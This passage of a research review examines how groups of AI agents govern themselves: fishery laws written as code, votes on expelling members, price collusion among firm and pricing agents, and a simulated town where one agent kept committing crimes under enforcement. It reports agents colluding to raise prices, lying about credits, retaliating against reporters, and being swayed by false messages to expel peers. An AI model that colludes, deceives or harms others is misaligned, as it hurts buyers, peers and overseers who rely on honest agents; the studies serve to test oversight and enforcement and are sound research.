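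Akkil and colleagues ran each setup several times but report only one run for each town. They describe the broad outcome as consistent but make no statistical claims. Hyland-Wood and colleagues, who rebuilt the town and added enforcement, found large differences between runs with identical rules. Emergence AI also chose cheaper models, and stronger models from the same companies might have governed differently.

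### Laws that run themselves

A law in ordinary language needs someone to interpret and implement it, which evidently went wrong in Lux's case. Rehm removed that step in GovSim-SelfGovern, a version of the fishery game in which agents write their laws as Python code and the game runs them.

Each month, five agents choose their catches and talk, and each may then propose one law. A law can limit catches, set the penalty for exceeding a limit, move savings between agents and a common treasury, or expel members. The game first tests each law on a copy of the fishery. A law fails if it creates resources from nothing, limits an agent's catch to less than it needs to survive, or expels everyone. The agent that proposed it then sees what went wrong and has two chances to fix it.

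The agents vote on the laws that pass the test. They see a one-sentence summary, written by the same model that plays the agents, and a list of what the law would change immediately, but normally not the code. A law passed by a simple majority runs every month until the agents repeal or amend it. If an agent catches more than the law allows, the game takes back the excess, by default all of it. Because an agent gains nothing by disobeying, the results are weak evidence of whether agents would obey willingly.

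Each of the five agents needs 7 tons of fish a month, or 35 tons in total. Rehm tested three settings, which differ in how much fish the lake can sustainably supply. The lake always starts full, at 100 tons, but in the two harsher settings its capacity shrinks by up to 15 tons a month until it reaches a minimum.

| Setting | Final capacity (tons) | Sustainable monthly catch at that capacity | Intact without laws | Intact with laws |
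|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 100 | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Duress | 65 | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | 56 | 28 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Under duress, all five agents can survive only if they save the early surplus and waste nothing. Under fatal scarcity, the lake cannot feed all five for the whole year, however well they manage it. "Intact" means the community lasted 12 months and nobody starved. An expelled agent does not count as starved, so an intact community may have fewer than five members.

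Each percentage comes from 40 runs, five for each of eight models. Rehm paired the runs with and without laws. Under abundance, only the community with laws stayed intact in 12 pairs, and only the one without laws did in three. If laws made no difference, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time (*p* = .035). Rehm made six comparisons, which raises the chance that at least one would look significant by luck. After Rehm's correction for this, the figure rises to *p* = .211, well above the usual threshold of .05.

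The benefit also varied by model. Communities of Claude Haiku 4.5 never stayed intact without laws but did so in four of five runs with them. With Mistral Small 4, success fell from three runs without laws to one with them. Mistral Large 3 failed every time. Without laws, its agents never overfished and the lake lasted all year, but on average more than three of the five starved, apparently because they caught too little. Passing laws did not help them. Five runs per model are too few to draw firm conclusions from any one of these differences.

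Across the three settings, the agents voted on 2,171 valid proposals and enacted 531. Nearly half of the proposals were catch limits, and about a third of those passed. Another 30% were welfare measures, which help poorer members, and these passed a little less often. Both kinds of law require modest sacrifices from members, but under fatal scarcity the agents had to decide who would leave.

### Deciding who must go

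When its capacity is lowest, a full lake yields 28 tons a month, which feeds exactly four agents. If one agent leaves early, the rest can survive. The agents understood this and often proposed expulsions. Laws that removed a particular member when tested made up 16.9% of proposals, but only 1.6% of those laws passed.

Voters often had good reason to object to the laws that agents proposed. Under fatal scarcity, 118 bills named the members they would remove, and 91 of those would have removed two or more, although a community that kept its lake full had to lose only one. Some of the larger cuts may have been necessary by then because the stock had already collapsed. Rehm concludes that the problem lay in the voting, since agents wrote laws that would have saved the community and then rejected them, but the agents who drafted the bills share the blame.

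Only one of the 91 passed. It removed four members, including its author, and three of those four voted for it. The community that passed it was the only one of the 40 to reach the end without starvation. The law was still flawed, because its code ranked agents by how long they had been in the game, while a comment in the code described a fair lottery.

Agents that wrote expulsion laws almost never named anyone in the code. They wrote general rules, such as removing whoever had caught least, and then saw in a sandbox test whom the rule would expel. In the runs without extended reasoning, they voted for their own bill 66% of the time when it would expel only others and 19% of the time when it would expel them too. With Qwen 3.5 122B, the figures were 85% and 3%. General rules are supposed to make lawmakers impartial because lawmakers can't tell whom the rules will affect, but these agents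 had seen the test results before they voted.

Rehm tried three ways out of the deadlock under fatal scarcity:

| Change | Runs that stayed intact | How the successful runs managed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 40 | By expelling four members |
| A reserve of 100 tons in the treasury | 11 of 40 | Ten kept all five members |
| Extended reasoning before proposing and deciding | 11 of 40 | All reduced their membership |
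| One agent enacts laws without a vote | 6 of 40 | Expulsion no longer needed a majority |

The reserve changed the problem itself. Five agents fall 7 tons short each month when the lake is at its lowest, so the 100-ton reserve could cover the gap for 14 months. The agents still had to pass a law to share it out, and most failed to. All eleven successes came from three of the eight models. But agents rarely proposed expelling anyone when the reserve was available.

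Extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, made agents more willing to pass laws of every kind. They enacted 62% of proposals with it, compared with 24% without it, and also passed more expulsions.

Having a dictator removed the voting problem but still worked less well than either of the other two changes. The improvement over ordinary majority rule could be due to chance (*p* = .062). Dictators approved every proposed expulsion law, although the software would not let a law expel the dictator. They enacted slightly fewer laws than the voters, and far fewer than the agents with extended reasoning. As Rehm points out, the result might reflect how few laws the dictators passed as much as how power was shared.

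Acting early may matter more than who decides. All seven communities that expelled someone in the first three months stayed intact, compared with only one of the six that waited until the seventh month or later. Communities healthy enough to act early may have been more likely to survive anyway.

### The same choice on different ballots

Expulsion laws were more likely to pass if they would remove a member only after the stock fell below some level. For these laws, the test in a good month showed nobody leaving. In the three versions of the fatal setting that kept the vote, 34% of these deferred expulsions passed, compared with 6% of those that named a victim.

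To find out why, Rehm took a law that one community had passed. When the stock falls to a set level, the law cuts all catches to the minimum and expels any agent that still cannot meet its needs. Rehm arranged the fishery so that exactly one agent would be unable to meet its needs, then varied the stock level that triggered the law. When the trigger was just above the current stock, the law expelled that agent immediately, and the ballot showed its name. When the trigger was 10 tons, the law had no immediate effect, and the ballot showed none. Agents approved the law 8% of the time when the ballot named the victim and 55% of the time when the expulsion was deferred. Seven of the eight models followed this pattern.

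One law expels a member today and the other does so only if the lake nearly empties, so they differ in more than form, though Rehm describes them as the same removal in two forms. Of the 66 deferred expulsion laws that communities enacted in the live games, only 24 were in runs that later removed anyone. A voter can sensibly accept a small risk of expulsion but reject certain expulsion, so part of the gap between 8% and 55% is a reasonable response to a milder law.

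A follow-up tested the timing of the removal separately from naming the victim. When the removal was immediate and unnamed, the ballot stated only that one agent would be removed. The ballot for a deferred, named removal also had a line identifying who would be removed if the stock fell that far.

| | Ballot gave no name | Ballot named the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Removal at once | 15.0% approved | 9.3% approved |
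| Removal only if the stock collapses | 55.0% approved | 33.0% approved |

The timing of a removal mattered more than whether the ballot named the victim. Naming the victim mattered mainly when the victim was the voter. For deferred removals, it cut approval from 54% to 15% among future victims, but only from 56% to 51% among other voters. Agents could have worked out who was in danger from the figures on the ballot, which showed whose catch was too small. Many seem not to have done so, or not to have acted on it until the ballot named the victim.

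Agents also voted differently depending on how the law was described, even when its effects stayed the same. The deferred expulsion won approval from 74% of agents who read a one-sentence summary and 35% of those who read the code. The summary disclosed the expulsion, and two-thirds of the agents who read it mentioned the removal when explaining their votes. Reading the code also made agents more suspicious of a harmless version of the law, so showing them the code reduced support for good laws as well as bad ones.

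In a separate test of 5,760 ballots, Rehm put different short notes in front of the same law, which expelled one named agent. Under fatal scarcity, 34% of agents accepted their own removal when there was no note, 91% did after a note about duty to the community, and 2.5% did after a note urging them to put their own survival first. Rehm credits this swing to "a single sentence of framing", but the duty note was a full paragraph that endorsed expulsion and promised that sacrifice would be rewarded. Rehm accepts elsewhere that the duty note's effect is an upper bound.

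Another note told agents that expulsion required a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning, none of which the case included. Approval for expelling another agent fell from 50% to 23%. A note stating that the expelled agent would not survive long lowered it only to 40%. Rehm takes this to mean that due process deters agents more than a peer's death does. But only the first note gave agents a rule that the law plainly broke, so the comparison may show obedience to stated rules more than indifference to death. Agents reported an ethical concern on more than 90% of ballots whichever note they read, so asking them whether they see a moral problem is a poor way to predict how they will vote.

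False information also worked, at least on one model. Rehm searched for a message that would persuade Qwen 3.5 Flash to expel a member when fish were plentiful. The winning message was written as an official correction and falsely claimed that the lake was failing, that the victim had agreed to leave and that the victim would receive support afterwards. Approval of the expulsion rose from 3 of 40 ballots to 37.

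### What agents legislate well

The fishery's agents did best at setting catch limits when the lake could feed everyone, and some could share out a reserve once they had one. Such laws let the community continue without imposing a loss on particular members. The agents were much worse at passing laws that did impose one, though human legislatures often put that off too.

The agents also wrote faulty laws for conditions that had not yet arisen. One community with a reserve passed a welfare law that topped up poor members' savings but did not deduct the money from the treasury. Whenever a member needed help, the game cancelled the payment because it created resources from nothing. The sandbox tested each law only in the current month, and it missed this mistake because nobody was poor at the time. Proposals for deferred expulsions also reached the ballot because nobody was expelled during the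 test.

Testing every law in a bad month as well as the current one would probably expose both problems before the vote. Rehm notes that laws written as code allow this kind of preview, but the agents could not order it. They wrote the fishery's operational rules, but Rehm had fixed the collective-choice rules, including the majority vote, the sandbox test and the contents of the ballot. An operator in the same position could let agents vote on everything and still sway many results by choosing when to test a law and whether voters read a summary or the code.

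## Making rules bind: instructions, punishment and prevention

To make agents follow a law they have passed, someone can tell them to obey it, punish them when they don't, or build the platform so that they can't break it. Rehm's fishery mostly relied on the third method, since the game took back any catch above the limit. Two projects from 2026 compare the methods more directly, one in a simulated market and the other in a rebuilt version of Emergence AI's violent town.

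### How two firms gain by dividing a market

In the market experiment, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had AI agents run rival firms under a public list of penalties. It is a Cournot market, named after the nineteenth-century economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, in which firms decide how much to make and the total determines the price. Two firms can each make two products, A and B. A unit of A costs the first firm 40 and the second firm 50, and for B the costs are the other way round. If the firms together make *Q* units of a product, each unit sells for

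100 − *Q*/2.

These numbers come from an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues, which Bracale Syrnikov's team set out to replicate. They give the following results per round:

| What each firm makes | Price of both products | Each firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Competing: 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other | 63.3 | 1,444 |
| Dividing the market: 60 of its cheaper product and none of the other | 70 | 1,800 |
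| Sharing the market evenly: 30 of each | 70 | 1,500 |

When the firms compete, they settle at outputs where neither could earn more by changing only its own output. If they divide the market instead, both firms gain, but buyers pay more and get 60 units of each product rather than 73.

A firm could break the division by adding 20 units of its rival's product to the 60 of its own. It would earn 2,000 that round and cut the rival's profit to 1,200. But if the rival then returned to competing permanently, the first firm would have gained 200 once and would lose 356 in every later round. Fear of retaliation can therefore keep each firm to its own product without any message or agreement, which economists call tacit collusion. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 divided the market in all ten runs reported for these costs.

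### A ban and a schedule of fines

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six pairs, three of the same model and three mixed. The agents were told to maximise long-run profit. They could not talk to each other, but they saw up to 30 rounds of prices, quantities and profits, and kept notes from round to round. Each pair played 15 times under each of three conditions, for 90 runs per condition.

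The first condition had no rules. In the second, the agents' instructions banned them from coordinating output, dividing up products and restricting production to raise prices. The ban mentioned that someone might monitor their decisions, but set no penalty.

The third condition used the public list of penalties, which the researchers call a governance graph because it maps the permitted moves between a firm's standings. A firm starts as active. If it seems to be colluding, it can receive a warning, then a fine, then a suspension that forces its output to zero for a fixed number of rounds. Fines take 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Warnings expire, and two rounds of better conduct earn a credit that lowers the fine by one level.

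Two ordinary programs, the Oracle and the Controller, run the graph. The Oracle checks each round's output for four signs of collusion: firms that change output together, firms whose output stays suspiciously alike, products that one firm dominates, and firms that specialise in one product. The Controller then applies and logs the penalty that the graph allows for the firm's current standing. Every round, both agents read a notice that gives each firm's standing and advice on how to recover.

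Ostrom's condition for compliance, *C* > *B* − *pS*, suggests why such fines might work. In the example, competing returns *C* = 1,444 and dividing the market *B* = 1,800. A fine of 35% makes *S* = 630, so competing is more profitable once the chance *p* of a fine in that round exceeds about 56%. With a fine of 100%, a chance of 20% is enough.

The researchers scored the runs by comparing each market with the competitive outcome and assigning it a tier from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion). The tier depends on how far one firm dominates each product and how far each firm specialises. The complete division in the example would be in tier 4.

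| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Mean total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The graph reduced collusion in all six pairs, but the ban had no reliable effect. Under the ban, the mean tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms ran on Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when both ran on GPT-5 Mini.

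The threat of penalties was rarely enough by itself. In 81 of the 90 runs under the graph, the Controller had to act at least once, and it issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions in total. Firms mostly seem to have changed course after the institution started to act against them. Fines account for some of the fall in profit, so the fall doesn't show how much buyers saved.

The experiment also can't show that the fines, rather than the notices, caused the effect. Every round, the notices included advice to "diversify across commodities", which was more practical than the advice the ban contained. A version with the notices but no fines would have separated the two effects.

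The tiers used to measure success are also a problem, because they are built from domination and specialisation, the same two things the Oracle penalised. If both firms made 30 units of each product, buyers would pay 70, the same as in a divided market, but the tier would be 0. The Oracle's check for output that stays alike might still catch this. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) raises the related difficulty that collusion depends on how a firm would react if its rival undercut it, which outcomes alone can't reveal. A firm may also specialise just because it makes one product more cheaply.

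### Instructions to pricing agents

Most research on algorithmic collusion concerns firms that set prices. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that simple programs that learn by trial and error can keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. Fish and colleagues later found that GPT-4 agents did the same without being told to collude. When the researchers added text about the danger of a price war to an agent's notes, the agent raised its prices, so the threat of retaliation probably helped keep prices high.

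Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated this experiment with the model DeepSeek-V3.1 and tested several remedies. Garra's collusion index is

(*p* − *p*ₙ) / (*p*ₘ − *p*ₙ),

where *p* is the average price, *p*ₙ the competitive price and *p*ₘ the price a monopolist would charge. The index is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. With the instructions that led to the highest prices, it averaged 0.57. A warning that someone was monitoring the market reduced it to 0.24.

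A hidden penalty reduced it to 0.08. Each round, a program subtracted from a firm's profit the amount it had overcharged so far, multiplied by a chance of detection that rose with prices. The agents saw only the lower profit, and Garra found no clear sign in their notes that they had recognised a regulator. An agent tries a high price, sees a poor profit and tries something else. This is not strictly deterrence, because the agent doesn't know about the penalty. Garra ran each version only seven times, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the order matches the Cournot result.

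Instructions worked far better in another experiment. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), pairs of GPT-5-mini agents charged 57% more than the competitive price. After a simple instruction to avoid collusion, they charged 29% less than that price. Each condition was run five times. GPT-5-mini is apparently the same model whose collusion got worse under the written ban in the Cournot market.

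The difference may lie in what the agents must do to obey. A pricing agent can avoid collusion just by lowering its price. A firm in the Cournot market has to make more of the product on which it earns less, while still under instructions to maximise profit. Neither study tested this explanation.

A weaker model may be unable to comply with an instruction not to collude. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports on a small DeepSeek model that charged an average of 1.67 when told only to maximise profit. When also told to avoid collusion, it charged 1.90, close to the monopoly price of 1.93. Adding Wikipedia's definition of a cartel raised the price to 2.07, which harmed buyers and also reduced the agents' profits almost to the competitive level.

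Keppo and colleagues point out that firms may have no incentive to put an effective instruction in the prompt, and that regulators may have no way to check whether they have. Prices in their experiment fell almost to the cost of production, an outcome few sellers would choose.

Changing the market can reduce collusion without the sellers' cooperation. Two far-sighted DeepSeek-R1 agents raised prices 22% above the competitive level, but only 7% when one of them couldn't see its rival's past prices. An agent can't retaliate against a price cut it doesn't see, so a platform that hides past prices removes the monitoring a cartel depends on. Adding competitors also helped, but not steadily. Prices rose to 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, then fell to 11% with four and 3% with five. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the smaller one learned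 to follow the larger one's lead.

### A town that refuses crimes

The original town had laws against violence and theft but no working punishment. Hyland-Wood and colleagues, at the company CoordX, rebuilt it from the published prompts and logs and ran four studies, with 79 runs in total. They fixed their hypotheses in advance and used only Grok agents, because the Grok town had been the most violent. They had a stake in the outcome, since two of the three authors designed the CoordX protocol, the record-keeping system under test, and all three designed the rules that run on it. They published every run and the code.

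In CoordX, every action is a digitally signed entry in a shared record. A small set of fixed rules, called a type, determines whether an entry is valid. The rules can depend on which tool the agent is using, who the agent is and how often it has done the same thing before. If the entry is invalid, the action never happens. The strict type in these studies blocked all four crime tools, which agents could otherwise use to punch, intimidate, steal and set fire to buildings.

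The first study ran each version of the town three times, for three simulated days. Towns without enforcement averaged 12.3 crimes. Towns where every action was signed but not checked did little better, averaging 8.7 crimes, and none of them was stable. The strict version allowed no crimes and refused 87 attempts, 73 of them by Anchor, which was meant to mediate the town's conflicts.

The software made crime impossible, so zero crimes is unsurprising, but the result does confirm that the rule held when agents kept testing it. Preventing crime did little for other problems, and one of the three strict towns still collapsed because its agents ran out of energy even though they had credits to buy more.

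A type can also allow a limited amount of something. In some towns, the type permitted a set number of each crime, based on Australian crime rates, and no town went over its limit. In one town, however, agents used up their allowance of intimidation and moved on to punching. A rule that blocks only the most common harm may just redirect agents to another.

### Better proof, same offender

The second and third studies tested deterrence. Hyland-Wood and colleagues first gave agents a reason to commit crimes. A punch or an act of intimidation now earned an agent 80 points of Influence, which raised its pay for work, and a thief could keep what it stole. Victims and witnesses could report a crime, and a proven report brought an immediate penalty.

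In one version, proof depended on witnesses, and a report's chance of success matched the rate at which police in New South Wales take legal action, from 6.5% for arson to 48.6% for intimidation. In the other version, a program looked up the signed entry, so it could prove every report of a real crime. Agents had to walk to the police station to make a report in the second study, but could do so from anywhere in the third.

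| Version of the town (five runs each) | Crimes | Reports | Proven reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second study, three days: no enforcement | 191 | 3 | 0 |
| Second study: witnesses | 267 | 43 | 17 |
| Second study: shared record | 260 | 11 | 11 |
| Second study: crimes refused | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third study, two days: witnesses | 154 | 50 | 21 |
| Third study: shared record | 118 | 39 | 36 |

Few agents made the walk, so the second study barely tested deterrence. Its results also varied widely between runs, from 2 to 123 crimes in the five towns with the shared record.

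The third study was a fairer test. The record proved 92% of reports, while witnesses proved 42%. Towns with the record had fewer crimes in four of the five matched pairs.

But punished agents kept committing crimes. After a penalty, they typically committed their next crime within one hour of game time, which usually meant their next turn, since agents took one turn an hour. Anchor received 54 of the 57 penalties and committed 86% of the crimes. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against those who had reported them, across the two versions.

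The other nine agents may have responded to the better proof. Together they committed 28 crimes in the towns with witnesses and 11 in the towns with the record. But the prompts in the record towns also said that "a reported crime is always proven", while the others said only that it might be. The drop in crime could have come from the proof itself or from being told about it.

### Why fines changed the firms but not Anchor

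The choice of model is probably not the reason, because firms run by Grok-4 Fast responded well to the governance graph. Their mean tier fell from 3.20 to 1.53. The comparison is imperfect because the town used a different Grok model.

The agents' goals are a more likely explanation. The firms' instructions were to maximise profit, and a fine reduces profit. Anchor's profile instructed it to seek conflict, and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict. A penalty gives an agent little reason to stop if it takes away something the agent isn't pursuing.

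The penalties in the town were also too weak to outweigh the gains from crime. An offender gained 80 points of Influence from an act of intimidation and lost 210 if a report of it was proven. By Ostrom's condition, offenders would lose more than they gained on average only if more than 38% of crimes ended in a proven report. The actual rate was 31% with the shared record and 14% with witnesses. Hyland-Wood and colleagues make a similar calculation and conclude that crime still brought a net gain under both systems.

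Heavier penalties might therefore have worked on an agent that cared about Influence, but some evidence suggests that Anchor would have carried on. In the second study, the researchers also ran towns in which Influence had no effect. If agents had been committing crimes for the reward, crime should have fallen in those towns. It fell in three of six matched pairs and rose in the other three.

Monitoring was also better in the market. The Oracle checked every firm in every round, and the firms could not retaliate against it. The town depended on victims and witnesses, who reported about a third of crimes and risked revenge when they did. Better proof would not help with the crimes that went unreported.

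Leaving punishment to agents may be worse still. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a game in which agents contribute to a common fund and can pay to punish one another. Punishment helped sustain contributions when humans played, but it slightly reduced them among small language models, and the agents that contributed more tended to be punished more. The researchers warn that a program converted the agents' written decisions into numbers, which may have introduced errors.

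Some penalties work even on agents that don't care about being punished, because they take away the means to offend. They also deter agents that do care. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests taking away an offender's tools, shared memory or communication channels, or excluding it from the network. The Cournot graph's suspension works this way, since a suspended firm can't make anything. If the town had locked Anchor out of the crime tools after its third proven offence, most of the crime would have ended there, though Hyland-Wood and colleagues did not test this.

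### When the host cheats

Everything so far depended on one honest program that checked actions and kept the log. Hyland-Wood and colleagues concede that an ordinary central log and filter could have produced the results of their first three studies without CoordX. Their fourth study tested whether a shared record adds anything when agents belong to different organisations and one organisation is dishonest.

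The ten agents belonged to three organisations. In one version of the town, the organisation that owned Anchor hosted the platform, so it refused crimes, kept the only log and judged every report. In the other version, each organisation ran its own copy of the checks. An agent's action took effect only if the two organisations that did not own the agent accepted it, and a report against an agent succeeded only if the same two confirmed the crime. Each version ran five times with everyone honest and five times with Anchor's organisation cheating.

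The researchers wrote the cheating into the software, so the host organisation was dishonest, not its agents. The organisation let its own agents' crimes through, deleted them from its log and filed false reports against the other two organisations' agents.

With an honest host, no crimes occurred in either version. The dishonest host let through 71 crimes, all by Anchor, and upheld all 55 of its own false reports, each time punishing an innocent agent. It rejected all 42 genuine complaints, including 15 from its own agents. Anchor committed more than half of its crimes against its own members. When each organisation ran its own checks, the same cheating led to no crimes and no false convictions.

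The agents never resisted the dishonest host, though the researchers had expected victims to stop reporting or to strike back. Agents of the two honest organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although none had succeeded. They attempted about as many crimes against the host's agents as they did when the host was honest, and nobody proposed removing one of its agents from the town. Part of the reason may be that they were told in their prompts that "a reported crime is proven from the record", which was no longer true. They also had only two days to lose faith. Even so, the result gives no support for relying on agents to notice a corrupt platform and act against it.

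The shared checks passed a fairly easy test. Only one organisation cheated, and the study did not examine what two could do together. Because every other organisation must accept an action, each has a veto that a dishonest organisation could use to block lawful actions, but none of the scripted cheats tried this. The agents also could not attack the protocol itself, because they could only call the town's tools.

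Checking in several places can also be slow. In the conference paper *Where Should Control Reside in Multi-Agent Language-Model Systems?* (2025), Caldeira and Sinha Banerjee had three agents answer 50 questions as a team. One classified each question, one looked up the answer and one summarised it. The researchers compared a single check at the end, a check by each agent on its own work, and a mixed system that skipped checks when confidence in the retrieved material was high.

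| | One check at the end | Each agent checks itself | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (0 to 1) | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Relevance of the answer (0 to 1) | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Transparency (0 to 1) | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Seconds per question | 22.0 | 102.4 | 20.9 |

Transparency here means how clearly the agents explained their reasoning, as judged by an AI model. Checking at every step improved transparency but took almost five times as long, and the answers were about equally helpful.

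Caldeira and Sinha Banerjee call all of this governance, but their system had no penalties and no agent in it had a reason to cheat. Their distributed version also has little in common with CoordX's, where the shared record protected the town because an organisation could not approve its own agents' actions. In theirs, each agent checks its own work, which may catch an honest mistake. The paper is useful for judging the overhead of frequent checks, but it doesn't show whether those checks would stop a dishonest agent.

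### What a refusal can't cover

A type can enforce a rule that depends on facts a program can always determine, such as which tool an agent used. It can't reliably enforce one that depends on what a message means to the agents that read it. In the rebuilt town, agents using only permitted tools could still insult or mislead one another, or agree to act against a third. Hyland-Wood and colleagues did not count such harms. In the original Claude town, agents also used ordinary messages to lie about having run out of credits.

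A stricter filter would not fully solve this. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite Glukhov and colleagues, who argue that no procedure can always tell whether a text carries a forbidden meaning, and that an attacker can assemble a forbidden result from permitted pieces. Filters can still catch many lies and threats, but they can't ensure that none get through, whereas the strict type reduced punches to zero.

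Some harms involve no forbidden act. Making 60 units of product A is lawful, and it becomes part of a collusive scheme only because of what the other firm does and how each would respond to a change. A platform could refuse to let a firm make just one product, but the firms could then make 30 of each and keep the price at 70. The Cournot study had to look for patterns over several rounds and penalise them afterwards, with the uncertainty that involves.

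Prevention can also hurt honest agents. The strict type removed only 4 of the town's 39 tools, and honest agents have no need to commit arson. But in a real market, the tool that enables a harm is often one that agents need for their work. Hyland-Wood and colleagues did not measure what honest agents lose when a type blocks something useful.

Removing agents' communication channels does not always stop them from coordinating. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes markets in which three to eight Claude agents sold goods that cost them all the same amount, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Hiding the listings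 might have prevented this, but buyers also need them to see prices.

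## Several centres of authority instead of one

The dishonest organisation in the rebuilt town could protect its own agents only while it alone checked actions, kept the log and judged complaints. Under polycentric governance, several partly independent authorities share these jobs. Its supporters present it as an alternative to having either one controller or none. They argue that no authority has enough power to abuse everyone, that authorities can try different rules and learn from the results, and that members who dislike one authority can move to another.

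### Gargantua and the crazy quilt

The idea comes from a dispute over American cities. A large urban area might contain many municipalities, counties and special districts, and reformers wanted to merge them into a single government. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) called that ideal "Gargantua", and argued that nobody should condemn the existing arrangement before studying how it worked. They defined a polycentric system as one with many formally independent centres of decision-making. The centres form a system only to the extent that they compete, make contracts with one another or turn to central mechanisms to resolve conflicts. Whether they do is an empirical question in each case.

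The first of the three, Vincent Ostrom, was Elinor Ostrom's husband, and the essay is also a chapter of his book *The Meaning of American Federalism* (1991). Much of it concerns the size of governments. Ideally, everyone affected by a decision would have a say in it, and no one else would. But when a city discharges sewage, the people downstream have no say, and when a city of three million plans a neighbourhood playground, most of those with a say are unaffected. No single size of government avoids both problems. Pasadena, for example, could not control its own smog because the polluted air covered much of southern California. Agents raise the same difficulty. A quota for a shared computer concerns only the agents that use it, but a rule against break-ins concerns every company whose systems they can reach.

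A small government also does not have to provide every service itself. Under the Lakewood Plan, which began in 1954, new cities near Los Angeles bought services from the county, neighbouring cities or private firms. The county sold policing in units of one patrol car on continuous duty. A city could set its own level of service and change suppliers if it was dissatisfied. A small agent platform could buy its monitoring from an outside company.

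Vincent Ostrom and colleagues argue that competition of this kind works only if people can compare how well different centres perform and the effects of each centre's decisions stay mostly within its borders. Competition makes matters worse when harm crosses borders, because a town that enforces costly pollution rules puts its own firms at a disadvantage. Such cases need a body that can settle the conflict and, if necessary, impose sanctions. In southern California, the state courts decided who could pump how much from shared groundwater. Local governments preferred courts to an agency with authority over them because judges ruled on one case at a time and otherwise left them alone.

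Without a common authority to settle disputes, bargaining can favour the strongest party. Los Angeles, for example, built the region's first major aqueduct and used the water to make neighbouring areas join the city. Polycentric governance as its founders described it therefore still needed some common authority, at least for disputes.

### Police forces and carbon credits

In the 1970s, Elinor Ostrom and others studied the police to test reformers' assumption that many small governments must be wasteful. As Ostrom recounts in her Nobel lecture, they found no case in which a large central department outperformed smaller ones that served similar neighbourhoods. In 80 metropolitan areas, departments rarely duplicated services to the same people. But areas did better when only a few organisations ran the radio systems and crime laboratories. The best size for an organisation therefore depended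 on its job, and the same is probably true of organisations that govern agents. For example, one registry might record who owns each agent on many platforms, while each platform writes its own posting rules.

Elinor Ostrom (2010), in *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, applied the same thinking to greenhouse gases. Cities, states and firms had begun to cut emissions without waiting for a global treaty. She thought they could use local knowledge and learn from one another's trial and error, while larger units dealt with free-riders and "local tyrants". A small centre can oppress its members, who may need a higher authority to appeal to. *The Continuing Case for a Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* adds resilience to these advantages.

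She also wrote that self-organised polycentric systems "are not a panacea". Polluting work can move to places with looser rules, firms may face inconsistent requirements, and participants can game the system. For example, some refrigerant makers could earn almost twice as much from credits for destroying a waste gas as from selling the refrigerants, and some apparently began production mainly to collect the credits.

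Agents can relocate much more easily than factories. If one marketplace penalises price-fixing, an operator can move its selling agents to another that doesn't. The freedom to leave makes it easier to escape good rules as well as bad ones.

### How large a group can discipline its leader

The freedom to leave is also a weak protection if the leader doesn't mind losing a member. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) models this problem. In each round, the *m* agents in a group, including its leader, each pay *K*/*m* towards a fixed cost *K*, such as the price of a shared server. Every member except the leader also loses *ℓ* per round because it no longer controls its own decisions.

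An agent that works alone pays the whole of *K*. Joining an honest leader is therefore worthwhile if *K*/*m* + *ℓ* is no more than *K*, which means that

*m* ≥ *K* / (*K* − *ℓ*).

In the worked case, *K* is 1 and *ℓ* is 0.6. The formula gives 2.5, so a group needs at least three agents.

The leader may not be honest. It can exploit a member, which transfers *d* from the member to the leader in every round. Nobody can leave for *L* rounds, and after each round the game continues with probability *δ*. When the lock-in ends, the exploited member notices and leaves with probability *α*. The remaining agents then split the cost among one fewer, so the leader's share rises by

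*K*/(*m* − 1) − *K*/*m* = *K* / (*m*(*m* − 1)).

This increase shrinks quickly as the group grows. The leader gains *d* for up to *L* rounds and then pays the increase for the rest of the game. Adding up both, with each later round weighted by the chance of reaching it, exploitation doesn't pay if

*m*(*m* − 1) ≤ *αKδ*ᴸ / (*d*(1 − *δ*ᴸ)).

The worked case sets *d* at 0.4, *δ* at 0.99 and *L* at 5, and assumes that every exploited member leaves, so *α* is 1. The right-hand side comes to about 48.5. Seven agents satisfy the condition, since 7 × 6 is 42, but eight do not, since 8 × 7 is 56. The same arithmetic gives the stakes at several sizes:

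| Group size | Honest member's cost per round (alone: 1) | Leader's expected gain from exploiting one member | Leader's expected loss when that member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.96 | 47.55 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 1.96 | 15.85 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 1.96 | 2.26 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 1.96 | 1.70 |
| 30 | 0.63 | 1.96 | 0.11 |

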